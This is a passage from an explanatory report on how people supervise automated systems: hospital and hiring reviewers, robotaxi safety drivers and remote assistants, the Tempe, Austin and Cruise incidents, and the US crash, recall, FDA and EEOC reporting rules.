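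A better method is to plant test cases with known answers among the real ones and measure the hit rate and the false-override rate directly. Some test cases should have a correct AI output and others a wrong one. A hundred planted errors would be enough to estimate a hit rate of around 60 per cent to within about ten percentage points. The hospital must remove the test cases before anyone acts on them. The two rates can then be combined with the tool's own error rate to work out whether review leaves fewer errors than using the tool alone.

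Green and the defenders of human review both want evidence that the review works, but they differ on what should happen until that evidence exists. This disagreement matters little in breast screening, because there is already a trial. Green's position is much stronger for hiring, because employers already rely on review to remove a tool's bias, and neither of the two large experiments found a form of review that did so.

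Wilson and colleagues point out that removing the recruiter would not help either, because people bring flexibility and accountability that the software lacks. An employer can at least run the planted-case test by inventing applicants who clearly meet or clearly miss the job's stated requirements and giving some of them the wrong rank. If the recruiters overturn the wrong ranks no more often than the right ones, the employer should stop counting their review as a safeguard and use the tool's own error rate to decide whether to keep it.

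## How safety drivers and remote staff supervise vehicles

A self-driving car acts on its own output at once, whereas radiologists and recruiters usually see a system's output before anyone acts on it. A person in the driving seat therefore has to catch errors while the car is moving, and people are bad at this when errors are rare. A remote assistant has the easier task of answering a query from a car that has often already stopped, but the answer can be wrong or come too late.

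### Three supervisory jobs

The driver of a partly automated car (level 2) has to supervise it constantly, because it can miss a hazard without warning. This driver is usually an ordinary car owner with no special training.

Safety drivers are employees who supervise test vehicles and follow set procedures. In 2018, Uber required its safety drivers to keep their hands hovering over the steering wheel and a foot over the brake. Companies still use safety drivers in new places. Digital Journal's *US robotaxi firm Waymo plans to launch in Germany* (2026) reported that Waymo would begin in Germany with specialist drivers at the wheel.

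A remote assistant works in an office and does not monitor any particular car. When a car meets something it cannot interpret, it sends the assistant a question, sometimes with a proposed answer. Waymo (2024) compares this to phoning a friend. The car stays in control and keeps using its own sensors while it waits. Waymo says its cars resolve the vast majority of such situations without help.

A safety driver can prevent a crash by taking over, but a remote assistant rarely has the chance. In January 2026 a Waymo car in Santa Monica, California, struck a nine-year-old who had run out between stopped cars near a school. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, describes the crash in its preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026). The car was travelling at 17 mph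 and braked before it hit the child, who had minor injuries. A remote assistant in Michigan then called emergency services and later directed the car to the kerb.

### Remote assistance and remote driving

Some companies have remote staff drive the cars with a screen and a steering wheel, but most American robotaxi companies say that theirs do not. *Towards a Joint Understanding of Remote Operation for Vehicles in Public Road* (Shi, Wolf and colleagues, 2026) sets out the definitions that SAE International uses. Remote assistance is limited to information or advice, while in remote driving a person performs some or all of the driving in real time, including steering and braking.

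Remote assistance differs from remote driving in what the vehicle does with the person's input. If a remote assistant tells the car that an object in the road is an empty bag, the car's own software still plans the path and steers. An assistant may also approve a manoeuvre the car has proposed or mark points for it to drive through. Shi and colleagues describe an intermediate case, remote intervention, in which someone orders a vehicle to stop or releases it to continue but never steers.

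Tesla told a Senate inquiry that its remote staff can drive a car at up to 10 mph. Changing Lanes, a newsletter, says the Chinese companies Baidu and WeRide also use true remote driving.

Hans and Walter (2025), in *Remote Assistance or Remote Driving*, argue that remote driving handles roadworks and crash scenes better than remote assistance. A remote driver can take over and drive through, whereas a remote assistant has to wait until the car has stopped before guiding it past the problem. Hans works for Vay, a company that develops remote driving, and the paper reasons through cases without testing either method. But the point about stopping is sound and matters a great deal when a car stops in front of an ambulance.

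Remote driving needs a fast and reliable connection. At 25 mph, a car travels about 3.4 metres in 300 milliseconds. If the video takes that long to arrive, the remote driver sees the car about 3.4 metres behind its actual position, and any command to brake takes more time to reach the car. At Tesla's limit of 10 mph, the distance is about 1.3 metres. An assistant identifying an object for a stationary car can tolerate much longer delays, as long as the scene has not changed in the meantime.

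### Why it is hard to watch a machine that rarely fails

Psychologists studied this problem long before automated cars existed. In the 1940s, Norman Mackworth asked people to watch a pointer move around a dial in small steps and to respond to its occasional double jumps. They had no other task, but they missed about 16 per cent of the double jumps in the first half-hour and more than a quarter after that.

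Reliable automation makes supervision harder. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reviewed the research and concluded that people detect failures less well when a system seldom fails, which it calls automation complacency. Suppose a car needs its driver to intervene once every 10,000 miles. At an average of 25 mph, the driver would watch for 400 hours, or about ten working weeks, between interventions. During that time, nothing rewards the driver for paying attention, and looking away for a few seconds almost never has consequences.

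A driver who has stopped paying attention also needs time to take over. Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton measured this in a driving simulator in 2017 by asking 26 people to resume control when there was no emergency. The participants took between about 2 and 26 seconds. The lack of urgency probably explains some of the longest times, but the range is a problem for anyone designing a system around an average driver.

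The NTSB had already found driver inattention and overreliance on automation among the causes of two level 2 crashes, in Florida in 2016 and California in 2018. After the Florida crash, it asked six carmakers to develop better ways to detect when drivers are disengaged and alert them. Such alerts can get drivers to look back at the road, but don't give them a reason to keep watching it.

### The crash in Tempe

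On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crossing. The car was a Volvo SUV that Uber had fitted with its own driving system. Rafaela Vasquez, the safety driver, was alone in it. The NTSB investigators reconstructed the last six seconds from the car's data and its inward-facing camera:

| Seconds before impact | Driving system | Safety driver |
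|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Radar detects Herzberg and the system classifies her as a vehicle | Has just looked down |
| 5.2 to 2.5 | Classification changes repeatedly between unknown object, vehicle and bicycle | Looking down |
| 1.5 | System sees an unknown object partly in its lane and plans to steer around it | Looking down |
| 1.2 | System recognises that a collision is imminent and suppresses braking for one second | Looks up about 0.2 seconds later |
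| 0.2 | System sounds an alert and plans to slow gradually | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Driver's steering disengages the system | Starts to steer left |
| 0 | Car hits Herzberg at about 39 mph | Brakes 0.7 seconds later |

The system detected Herzberg early enough but never classified her as a pedestrian. Whenever the software changed her classification, it discarded her earlier positions and treated her as a new object. It therefore kept predicting that she would stand still or move along the next lane, although her positions over several seconds would have shown that she was walking across the road. Uber had also not designed the software to account for pedestrians who cross away from a crossing, even though its training for safety drivers covered them.

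Uber's engineers added the one-second delay because they worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. The delay gave the system time to check the hazard and the driver time to take over, but the system did not alert the driver when the delay began. When it ended, the system would brake hard only if that would prevent the collision. Otherwise, it would sound an alert and slow gradually, even though harder braking could have made the impact less severe.

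Vasquez was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down towards it for 34 per cent of the time the car was moving on public roads, once for 26.5 seconds without a break. She looked down 23 times in the nearly three minutes before the crash. According to the NTSB, an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to see Herzberg and start to respond. Earlier in the drive, when the system warned Vasquez that it was disengaging, she took control within three seconds. At its speed before the crash, the car travelled about 60 metres in three seconds, but the alert came about 4 metres before impact.

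Uber had also removed several safeguards that could have compensated for an inattentive driver. Volvo's collision warning and automatic emergency braking switched off whenever Uber's system was driving, because the two companies' radars could interfere and the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements. Its braking system avoided her in 17 and reduced the impact to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, so those results are probably somewhat optimistic.

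Until the autumn of 2017, Uber put two people in each test car, one to watch the road and one to record unusual events. It then gave both tasks to the driver so it could run more cars. A second person would almost certainly have noticed the television show playing on the driver's phone, and might have noticed Herzberg.

Managers could have noticed it too, since every car had a camera facing the driver, but they seldom checked the recordings. Between April 2017 and February 2018, they caught 18 safety drivers breaking the phone rule in the few checks they made, and Uber dismissed nine of them. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone had reviewed a recording of Vasquez. Uber knew that some of its drivers used their phones but still relied on an attentive driver as its main protection in an emergency.

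When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it put two people in each car again. A new camera system sent an immediate alert to the car and a report to a supervisor if the driver looked away for several seconds. Uber left Volvo's braking system on and dropped the one-second delay. In Uber's simulation, the updated software began braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact and avoided the crash. These changes took nine months and did not depend on finding more attentive drivers.

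### Who was prosecuted

Arizona prosecutors said in 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable, Smart Cities Dive reported. They charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in September 2020. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment, a lesser offence, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation, according to Newsday (2023).

The NTSB does not assign legal blame, but its findings cover more parties than the prosecution did. It gave the probable cause as Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the system because she was distracted by her phone. It also listed several contributing factors, including Uber's poor risk assessment, its weak oversight of safety drivers and its failure to deal with their complacency, Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing, and Herzberg's decision to cross where she did.

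*Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, an article in the Arizona State Law Journal, asks whether it is reasonable to expect anyone to respond instantly in such a situation. That is a good question about safety drivers in general, but it fits Vasquez poorly because watching a television show is a choice, not a lapse of concentration. The stronger complaint is that only the driver faced charges, although her employer had already seen this kind of misconduct and had the cameras to detect it.

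### A wrong answer in Austin

In the Tempe crash, the human failed to intervene. In Austin, Texas, on 12 January 2026, a Waymo car did the right thing until a human told it something false. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives the sequence:

1. At about 7:55 a.m. a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street to pick up children. Its red lights were flashing and its two stop arms were out. Texas law requires drivers to stop for a bus in this situation.
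2. The Waymo car, which had nobody in it, approached from the opposite direction and stopped. It was the first vehicle to do so.
3. Three cars driven by people passed the bus in the lane beside it.
4. The Waymo car contacted remote assistance with the question "is this a school bus with active signals?"
5. Another car passed the bus.
6. A remote assistant in Novi, Michigan, answered "No".
7. The Waymo car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, and the car behind it followed.

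Nobody was hurt. The NTSB's preliminary account, released on 3 March 2026, does not explain why the assistant answered "No". The assistant may have had a poor view of the bus, misread the question, or drawn the wrong conclusion from the other cars.

Futurism quotes Waymo's head of operations as saying that assistants provide advice "which the system can decide to use or reject". This safeguard should work when the advice conflicts with something the car has identified with high confidence, such as a wall that lidar shows in the suggested path. But a car requests help when its confidence is low, so it has little basis for rejecting the answer. In Austin, the car could have detected that the answer was wrong only if it had already had the information it was requesting.

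The assistant's wrong "No" was also far more dangerous than a wrong "Yes" would have been. It sent the car past a bus that was loading children, while a wrong "Yes" would have kept the car waiting a little longer for a stop signal that wasn't there. For questions like this one, a company could require a second assistant to agree before the car moves. That would roughly double the work on those questions, but it should be manageable if they are a small share of the total.

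Waymo had already recalled its cars in December 2025 to update the software that controls how they behave around school buses. The update could not have prevented this error, because the car had stopped as it should.

### How many assistants a fleet needs

The number of assistants who are busy on average equals the number of requests per minute multiplied by the minutes each one takes. Suppose 3,000 cars each send one request an hour and an assistant needs one minute to deal with it:

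3,000 requests an hour × 1 minute = 3,000 minutes of work an hour = 50 assistants busy

A company with exactly 50 assistants would soon have a queue, because requests do not arrive evenly. Having 70 looks like a comfortable margin, since more than 99 per cent of requests would get an immediate answer if they arrived at random.

If a citywide disruption multiplied requests by ten, the company would need 500 assistants by the same calculation, but it has 70. They could answer only 70 of the 500 requests arriving each minute. If each car stood still until it got an answer, the queue would grow until the cars still moving sent only 70 requests a minute. At one request per car every six minutes, that is 420 cars. The other 2,580 would be standing in the road, and each request would take about 37 minutes to answer.

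This worst case assumes that the whole fleet is in one city and that every question stops a car. If only a third of the cars were in the affected city, the company would need 200 assistants, which is still nearly three times as many as it has.

The published figures are close to those in the example. Waymo described its remote operation in *Advice, not control* (2026) and a letter to a senator, both from February 2026. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that Waymo had about 70 assistants on duty at any time for some 3,000 robotaxis, or one for every 43 cars. About half of its assistants were in Arizona and Michigan and half in the Philippines. The 70 include an American team that deals with collisions and the police, so fewer than 70 are available for routine questions.

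These figures limit how much help the cars can be getting. Even if all 70 assistants were always busy, they could provide an average of only 1.4 minutes of help per car per hour. The average for cars on the road would be somewhat higher, since part of the fleet is always parked or charging. The figures show that Waymo's assistants aren't secretly driving the cars, but not whether there are enough assistants for a day when many cars need help at once.

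The fleet has also grown, reaching 4,488 vehicles in November 2026, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). Waymo would need about 105 assistants on duty to keep the February ratio. It might need fewer if the software improved and needed help less often, but new cities also bring new problems. *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (The Star, 2026) reports that the cars, by then in 15 American cities, kept encountering situations they were not prepared to handle.

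### The San Francisco power cut

A power cut that began on 20 December 2025 put out traffic lights across much of San Francisco and led Waymo to take its fleet there off the road. Hundreds of Waymo cars stalled at junctions and blocked emergency vehicles, according to School Bus Fleet's *Senate Report*, and the mayor asked for the cars to be taken off the streets.

Waymo explained afterwards that its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop but sometimes ask a remote assistant to confirm. The cars got through more than 7,000 dark lights that day, but so many asked for confirmation at once that a backlog built up and some waited in the road for an answer. Waymo didn't publish the number of requests or how long the cars waited, so outsiders can't tell how closely the day resembled the example above. In both cases, though, a safeguard that worked for isolated requests failed when many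 cars needed it at once.

Waymo's remedy was to give the cars information about power cuts so that they could proceed more decisively. This makes more sense than keeping hundreds of spare remote assistants for a rare event, and one person could in principle confirm for every car in a district that the lights were out. But a car that sends fewer questions to staff makes more decisions without human help, so the company has to know which questions it can safely drop. Confirming that a traffic light is dark during a known power cut adds little, while a question about a school bus is worth the wait if staff answer it correctly.

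Driverless cars are designed to stop when they cannot continue safely, a state that engineers call a minimal risk condition. In *When Stopping Fails*, Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues (2026) collected cases from news reports and public records in which stopping caused the problem. In 2023, about ten robotaxis stopped together in San Francisco's North Beach neighbourhood and blocked its narrow streets. Others have obstructed fire engines and trams. These cases show that a stopped car is safe only if the traffic around it can manage without the space it occupies, but they can't show how often such problems occur per mile.

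Remote help can be too slow in these cases even when somebody answers. Police officers and paramedics make decisions within seconds, and Tandon and colleagues point out that a remote assistant adds delay and work for them. An officer can end up supervising the car in an emergency without having been hired or trained to do so. Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026) reported that when a Waymo car stalled near a mass shooting in Austin in early 2026, a police officer got in and drove it out of the way.

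### The Senate inquiry

In February 2026 Senator Edward Markey, a Democrat from Massachusetts, sent 14 questions about remote staff to Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox. His office published the results at the end of March in *Remote Back Seat Operators*.

All seven companies refused to disclose how often their remote staff help the cars. The senator's office argues that the public needs this number to judge how autonomous the cars are. The number would be useful but easy to misread. A car may request help often because it is poorly designed or because it is designed to be sensibly cautious, and if the public ranked companies by this figure, each would have a reason to make its cars request less help. How long cars wait for an answer and how often the answer is wrong would be more informative. Companies could measure the error rate by sending staff recorded scenes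 with known correct answers, just as a hospital can plant test cases among a radiologist's scans.

Waymo was the only company with assistants overseas. It requires those in the Philippines to have a local driving licence, but not an American one. At the other companies, all remote staff had American licences except for a few at Motional who could not get one because of a disability. Markey's office considers a foreign licence inadequate because road rules differ between countries. The concern is reasonable, though specific training and tests on American rules might address it better than a general driving test taken years ago.

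The companies also reported how long a signal takes to travel one way between car and assistant:

| Company | Usual delay (milliseconds) | Worst case, where given |
|---|---|---|
| May Mobility | 100–140 | 500 |
| Waymo, staff in the US | 150 | – |
| Waymo, staff overseas | 250 | – |
| Nuro | 200 | – |
| Motional | 300 from the car, 80 to it | – |
| Zoox | – | 333 |

Aurora and Tesla gave neither an average nor a worst-case delay. The omission is serious for Tesla because its staff can drive the cars remotely, and the report cites research suggesting that a 300-millisecond delay can make remote driving dangerous. No research has established a comparable limit for remote assistance. An assistant usually takes several seconds to look at a scene and answer, so the extra tenth of a second when the assistant is in the Philippines probably makes little difference.

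The report uses the school bus incident to cast doubt on the companies' assurance that their cars would ignore dangerous advice, and the incident does support that criticism. The report also asks whether the assistant lacked an American licence or received outdated images because of a slow connection. Neither seems likely, because the assistant was in Michigan, where Waymo's usual delay is 150 milliseconds, and the bus had its stop arms out the whole time. The most serious known error by a Waymo assistant was therefore made by someone in the US-based half of the workforce, which worries the senator less than the overseas half.

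### Rules for remote staff

No federal standard in the United States covers the training, number or response times of remote staff. Markey asked the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration to investigate and said he was working on legislation. States have gone a little further. California requires driverless cars to have a communication link and, since July 2026, a two-way voice device that lets emergency workers beside a car speak to a remote employee. Such a device might have helped the officer in Austin, but only if someone had answered quickly.

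Germany's 2021 law on autonomous driving requires a "technical supervisor" for driverless vehicles. Hans and Walter describe the supervisor as someone who is responsible for compliance with traffic law but does not have to monitor the driving constantly. If a vehicle cannot continue, it proposes a manoeuvre, such as crossing a solid line to get around a broken-down lorry, and the supervisor decides whether to approve it. The supervisor must also be able to deactivate the vehicle. If an instruction would endanger people, the vehicle must reject it and stop safely.

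German law specifies who has to decide, while American rules leave that to each company. Germany's 2022 ordinance also required supervisors to have an engineering degree or a technician's qualification. That background helps them judge whether a vehicle with a faulty sensor can continue. It is less clearly useful for telling whether a school bus has its lights on, and it would not help a supervisor get through a long queue of requests faster. German law treats remote driving separately, under an ordinance that has allowed it on a trial basis since December 2025.

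## How failures are reported and corrected

Reviewers and remote staff miss some errors. Correcting these requires someone to notice the harm, an authority to hear about it, and the power to force a change. In the United States, the federal government learns of serious robotaxi crashes within days. It learns of a missed diagnosis only if someone recognises that the software contributed to the error. No federal rule requires employers to report a biased tool for ranking job applicants to anyone.

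### What robotaxi companies must report

NHTSA, the federal vehicle-safety regulator, first ordered companies to report crashes of automated vehicles in 2021. The version now in force, NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), applies to a list of named developers and operators. A company must report a crash if its driving system was on at any time from 30 seconds before the impact until the crash ended. For self-driving cars, there are two deadlines:

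- **Five days** if someone dies or goes to hospital, if a vehicle hits a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user, if an airbag goes off, or if a vehicle needs towing.
- **The 15th of the following month** for lesser crashes, if the damage probably exceeds $1,000, if no other vehicle was involved, or if the self-driving car was the one that struck something.

The reporting deadline runs from when the company hears of the crash from any source, including a news report or a lawsuit, even if it has not verified the facts. A company can be fined up to $27,874 a day for late, incomplete or false reports, with a cap of about $139 million for a related series of violations. NHTSA publishes the reports, but a company can ask it to withhold the software version, whether the car was within its operating limits, and the description of what happened. Those are the details an outsider most needs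 to work out why a car crashed.

The order covers only crashes, which it defines as physical impacts that cause damage or injury. In May 2026, NHTSA rejected suggestions to include near misses because doing so would add to the reporting burden (*Agency Information Collection Activities*, 2026). The agency left the order unchanged and said it planned to make it a permanent regulation.

NHTSA estimates that the industry spends 19,208 hours a year on the current reports, roughly the work of ten full-time employees. Requiring reports of near misses could multiply that, since braking hard for a cyclist is arguably a near miss. NHTSA could instead require reports of a few serious traffic violations, such as passing a stopped school bus or entering a closed lane, which are much easier to define than near misses.

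Reporting is quick when there is a crash. NHTSA (2026) records that when a Waymo car struck a child in Santa Monica, the company told the agency that day and filed the formal report five days later. Waymo's problems with school buses became known in a different way.

### From a television video to a recall

On 22 September 2025, an empty Waymo car pulled out of a side street in Atlanta and stopped beside a school bus that was letting children off. It then drove around the front of the bus and down the other side, past the extended stop arm. WBHM's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* reports that a local station, WXIA-TV, aired video of a Waymo car driving around a school bus.

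NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation on 17 October. Its summary, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), lists one media report as the basis and no reports from the manufacturer. There had been no collision, so the crash-reporting order did not apply. Because Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week, the agency reasoned that they had very probably driven around stopped school buses before.

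A defect investigation begins with a preliminary evaluation. NHTSA can demand documents, proceed to a fuller engineering analysis and eventually order a recall, though the company can contest the order in court. Companies start most recalls themselves, often while an investigation is open. Once a company decides that its product has a safety defect, it must notify the agency within five working days.

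*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (NHTSA, 2025) contains Waymo's account of the cause. The cars have features that keep them from blocking priority vehicles, including buses. In August 2025 Waymo released software with a new method of predicting what other road users would do. The new software sometimes treated a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus, and drove the car on to clear the path.

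| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| Mid-September 2025 | Waymo rolls the new software out widely |
| 22 September | A car passes the bus in Atlanta |
| 17 October | NHTSA opens its evaluation |
| 30 October | Waymo decides to release an urgent fix |
| 5–17 November | Waymo updates all the affected cars |
| 2 December | Waymo's Safety Board decides on a recall |
| 10 December | Waymo files the recall, covering 3,067 vehicles |
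| 6 November 2026 | NHTSA opens an inquiry into the fix |

Every affected car already had the new software when Waymo filed the recall. The filing added a public explanation of the fault and a stated remedy that NHTSA could check against later events. Waymo reported 12 traffic citations and no collisions linked to the fault. It also reported that it had detected a first case through its own monitoring on 22 September, the day of the Atlanta incident.

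The local authorities who saw the violations had little power to stop them. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that Texas authorities asked Waymo to suspend service in school districts, and that the company declined because it believed its recent fixes were enough.

### The inquiry into the fix

NHTSA opens a recall query when it doubts that a recall has solved the problem. On 6 November 2026 it opened one covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles. According to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), the agency said most of the incidents it had identified came after Waymo finished the recall update. The Austin school district had documented 19 school bus violations, and schools in Atlanta had recorded six. In one of the Austin violations, a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student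 was crossing.

Finding most of the violations after the fix does not yet show that it failed. The faulty software was in wide use for about nine weeks before Waymo finished replacing it, and almost a year passed between then and the query. Even excluding the summer holidays, a constant rate of violations would put about four in five of them after the fix, so the rate could have fallen substantially and still left a majority in that period. The fleet also grew. To measure the change, NHTSA needs to know how many stopped buses the cars met in each period as well as how many they passed.

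Outsiders cannot do this calculation because NHTSA marked the total number of incidents as confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), a blog's reading of the filing. Waymo told reporters that it had received no citations since March.

A recall can also fix the defect it describes but leave children exposed to the same danger from another source, such as the remote assistant's wrong answer in Austin in January 2026. The NTSB is investigating that incident and similar ones, including one two days later involving a bus on a special-needs route. It can recommend changes to Waymo but not order them.

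### Waymo's freeway failures and California's restriction

Waymo's problem with closed freeway lanes was handled in a similar way until a state regulator intervened. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes six events in Phoenix in April 2026 in which cars drove past signs for closed ramps and into construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had made changes. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes because the software failed to recognise the construction zone or gave more weight to avoiding other hazards. Waymo restricted freeway driving again, recalled 3,871 vehicles and had updated them all by 29 June.

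The problem continued with the new software. Rivers reports that Waymo's later recall documents list eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November. Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) describes two of the episodes that led to the state's response. On 5 November, three cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, a car tried to get past highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic in San Francisco.

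From 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. It called the cars an "imminent hazard to public safety", citing repeated incursions into zones with construction workers and equipment. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’: California DMV Restricts Waymo Freeway Operations* (2026) reports that, according to the department, these incidents came after the restrictions and corrections that followed earlier incidents on 18 May. The ban lasts until Waymo demonstrates effective corrective action. The cars may still use other streets in California. Waymo itself suspended freeway trips in its other markets.

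The state acted within a week of the Burlingame incident, whereas NHTSA opened its school-bus query nearly a year after Waymo's fix. Some of that difference reflects the immediate danger to road workers, but the two agencies also have different powers. The department can restrict the permit that Waymo needs, while NHTSA has no such permit to restrict. The state's utilities commission explains that the department grants the permit only if it is satisfied that the cars pose no unreasonable risk (CPUC, 2026).

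Under California's newer rules, police at the scene can cite the company for an autonomous car's traffic violation, and emergency officials can have a fleet directed to leave or avoid an area within two minutes, according to California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited*.

Waymo filed two more federal recalls on 19 November, and both appear to cover its whole fleet. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that one concerns closed freeway lanes and that Waymo has not finished a remedy, so its cars are staying off freeways for now. The other concerns police officers' hand signals and followed a collision in which a car obeyed an officer who was then briefly blocked from view. Waymo had already completed the update for that recall on 6 November.

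Federal rules allow a company to file a recall before it has a remedy. NHTSA (2026) accepted an earlier Waymo recall that used tighter weather limits as a stopgap, but required an amended report describing the final remedy. This makes sense for a robotaxi fleet because the company owns every car and can enforce the stopgap overnight.

### What Cruise left out

Regulators learn much of what they know about a robotaxi crash from the company. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi belonging to Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The robotaxi braked, hit her and stopped. Its software misclassified the collision as a side impact, so the car began to pull over, as programmed, and dragged her about 6 metres at up to 7 mph.

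Cruise showed state officials a video at a meeting the next day. The Department of Motor Vehicles later said that the video it saw ended when the car first stopped. The law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise hired to investigate, concluded that staff had tried to play the full video over a poor internet connection and had relied on it to show the dragging, which they did not mention. The department heard about the dragging from another agency, obtained the full video on 13 October and suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October.

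Cruise's written report to NHTSA also omitted the dragging. In 2024 the company agreed to pay the agency $1.5 million, and then a $500,000 criminal fine for filing a false report. The fines mattered far less than the lost permits, because General Motors had already spent more than $10 billion on Cruise. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business that December.

Although this crash happened on a city street and police and firefighters attended, officials missed the most important fact for several days because the best evidence was on the company's servers. If companies had been required to hand over the complete video and sensor data after every serious injury, officials would have relied much less on how the company chose to describe the crash.

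### How device failures reach the FDA

American developers of medical devices must tell the FDA about any death or serious injury that their product may have caused or contributed to. They must also report any malfunction that would likely cause such harm if it happened again. They normally have 30 days from learning of the event, or five working days if it calls for urgent action to protect the public.

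Hospitals have ten working days to report a death to both the FDA and the developer. They report a serious injury to the developer, and to the FDA only if they do not know who made the device. They do not have to report malfunctions that hurt nobody. Reporting is voluntary for individual doctors and patients. The FDA publishes the reports in a database called MAUDE.

Medical device recalls are also mostly voluntary. The developer corrects or withdraws the product, and the FDA classifies the recall by how dangerous the fault is. The agency can order a recall if a device would probably cause serious harm or death, but it rarely has to.

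### Why a missed diagnosis may never count as a device failure

All these duties begin when someone suspects the device. Suppose software that looks for brain bleeds fails to flag one, so the scan keeps its ordinary place in the queue and a radiologist finds the bleed three hours later. The patient's record shows a late diagnosis on a busy night. If the radiologist misses the bleed too, the hospital has a radiologist's error to investigate. In either case, the software's failure is discovered only if someone checks its output for that scan.

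A single missed bleed may not look like a malfunction. Software with a sensitivity of 90 per cent will miss one bleed in ten even when it works as its developer promised. If an update cuts sensitivity to 80 per cent, a hospital with 100 bleeds a year will have 20 misses instead of 10. Those misses will be spread over many radiologists and twelve months, and the extra ten will look no different from the expected ones. *Sharp focus* (Harvey, 2026) warns that a model's performance can decline at a new hospital for months before anyone notices.

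The reports that do arrive are often uninformative. In 2024 Handley and colleagues examined 429 FDA safety reports on devices that use AI. They judged that AI might have played a part in 108, and could not tell in another 148 because the reports contained too little information. Babic and colleagues (2025) linked 943 reports to the 823 AI devices they studied, and a handful of products accounted for nearly all the reports. Most of the devices had none, which could mean they were safe, that few hospitals used them, or that nobody connected an error with the software.

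Recalls provide somewhat better evidence. Lee and colleagues (2025, *JAMA Health Forum*) looked at 950 AI devices authorised up to November 2024 and found 182 recalls affecting 60 of them. The most common reason was an error in diagnosis or measurement. About 43 per cent of the recalls came within a year of authorisation, which suggests that testing before sale missed faults that ordinary use soon exposed. Devices without reported clinical validation were more likely to be recalled. About 6 per cent of the devices had a recall, but this is not a failure rate because it leaves out faults that nobody detected. Some of the devices are scanners and other machines that can also break for reasons unrelated to AI.

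### The FDA's project with ECRI

The FDA has hired ECRI, a non-profit that studies the safety of medical technology, to help develop a way to evaluate AI devices in real use. ECRI's chief executive, Marcus Schabacker, announced the contract on 18 November 2026, according to Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026). ECRI is looking for American hospitals to help build a framework for measuring how devices perform over time. Schabacker gave no timetable, budget or names of participating hospitals. ECRI's existing network for reporting device problems now also accepts reports about AI, and has begun to receive them.

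The reporting network can only collect problems that clinicians notice. Hospitals could also find problems that clinicians miss, such as the ten extra bleeds, by comparing the software's output with the final diagnosis for a sample of patients. That comparison takes specialists' time, and it is unclear who would pay. Harvey thinks the wider move in Britain, the EU and the United States from approval towards post-market monitoring could benefit patients, but only if someone enforces and funds the monitoring.

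Schabacker also urged hospitals to decide, before buying a tool, who has the authority to intervene. A national system could warn a hospital that a tool has become less accurate, but someone on site would still have to suspend it and later decide when it was safe to use again.

### Why rejected applicants cannot see a pattern

A job applicant has even less evidence of a failure than a patient does. Suppose 500 men and 500 women apply for a job, and a ranking tool shortlists 60 of the men and 36 of the women. If the tool treated equally qualified men and women alike, a gap that large would arise by chance only about once in a hundred times. The employer can see the gap in its own records, but a rejected woman learns almost nothing about bias from her rejection, because the tool rejected 88 per cent of the men and nearly 93 per cent of the women.

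The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces the main federal laws against discrimination at work, relies mainly on complaints from job applicants. An applicant normally has to complain within 180 days, or 300 where a state or local agency enforces a similar law. The EEOC can then demand the employer's records. Its commissioners can also open a case without a complaint, but they seldom do.

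A complaint can succeed if the bias is crude enough. The EEOC accused iTutorGroup, a tutoring company, of using software that automatically rejected women aged 55 or over and men aged 60 or over. An applicant discovered this by submitting the same application twice with different birth dates and getting an interview only with the later one. The company paid $365,000 to settle in 2023. This test can reveal a fixed age limit, but it would probably not expose a model that deducts a few points for career breaks, because one applicant cannot tell a small penalty from a difference in who else applied.

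### Federal policy on disparate impact

A tool that ranks job applicants can produce a gap in selection rates between groups without anyone intending it. This is called disparate impact in American law, and Title VII of the Civil Rights Act covers it as well as intentional discrimination.

In April 2025 President Trump signed an executive order directing federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate-impact rules. That September the EEOC gave its staff until the end of the month to close remaining complaints based only on disparate impact. The agency still pursues intentional discrimination. Applicants may still sue, because an executive order cannot repeal Title VII, and states may still enforce their own laws.

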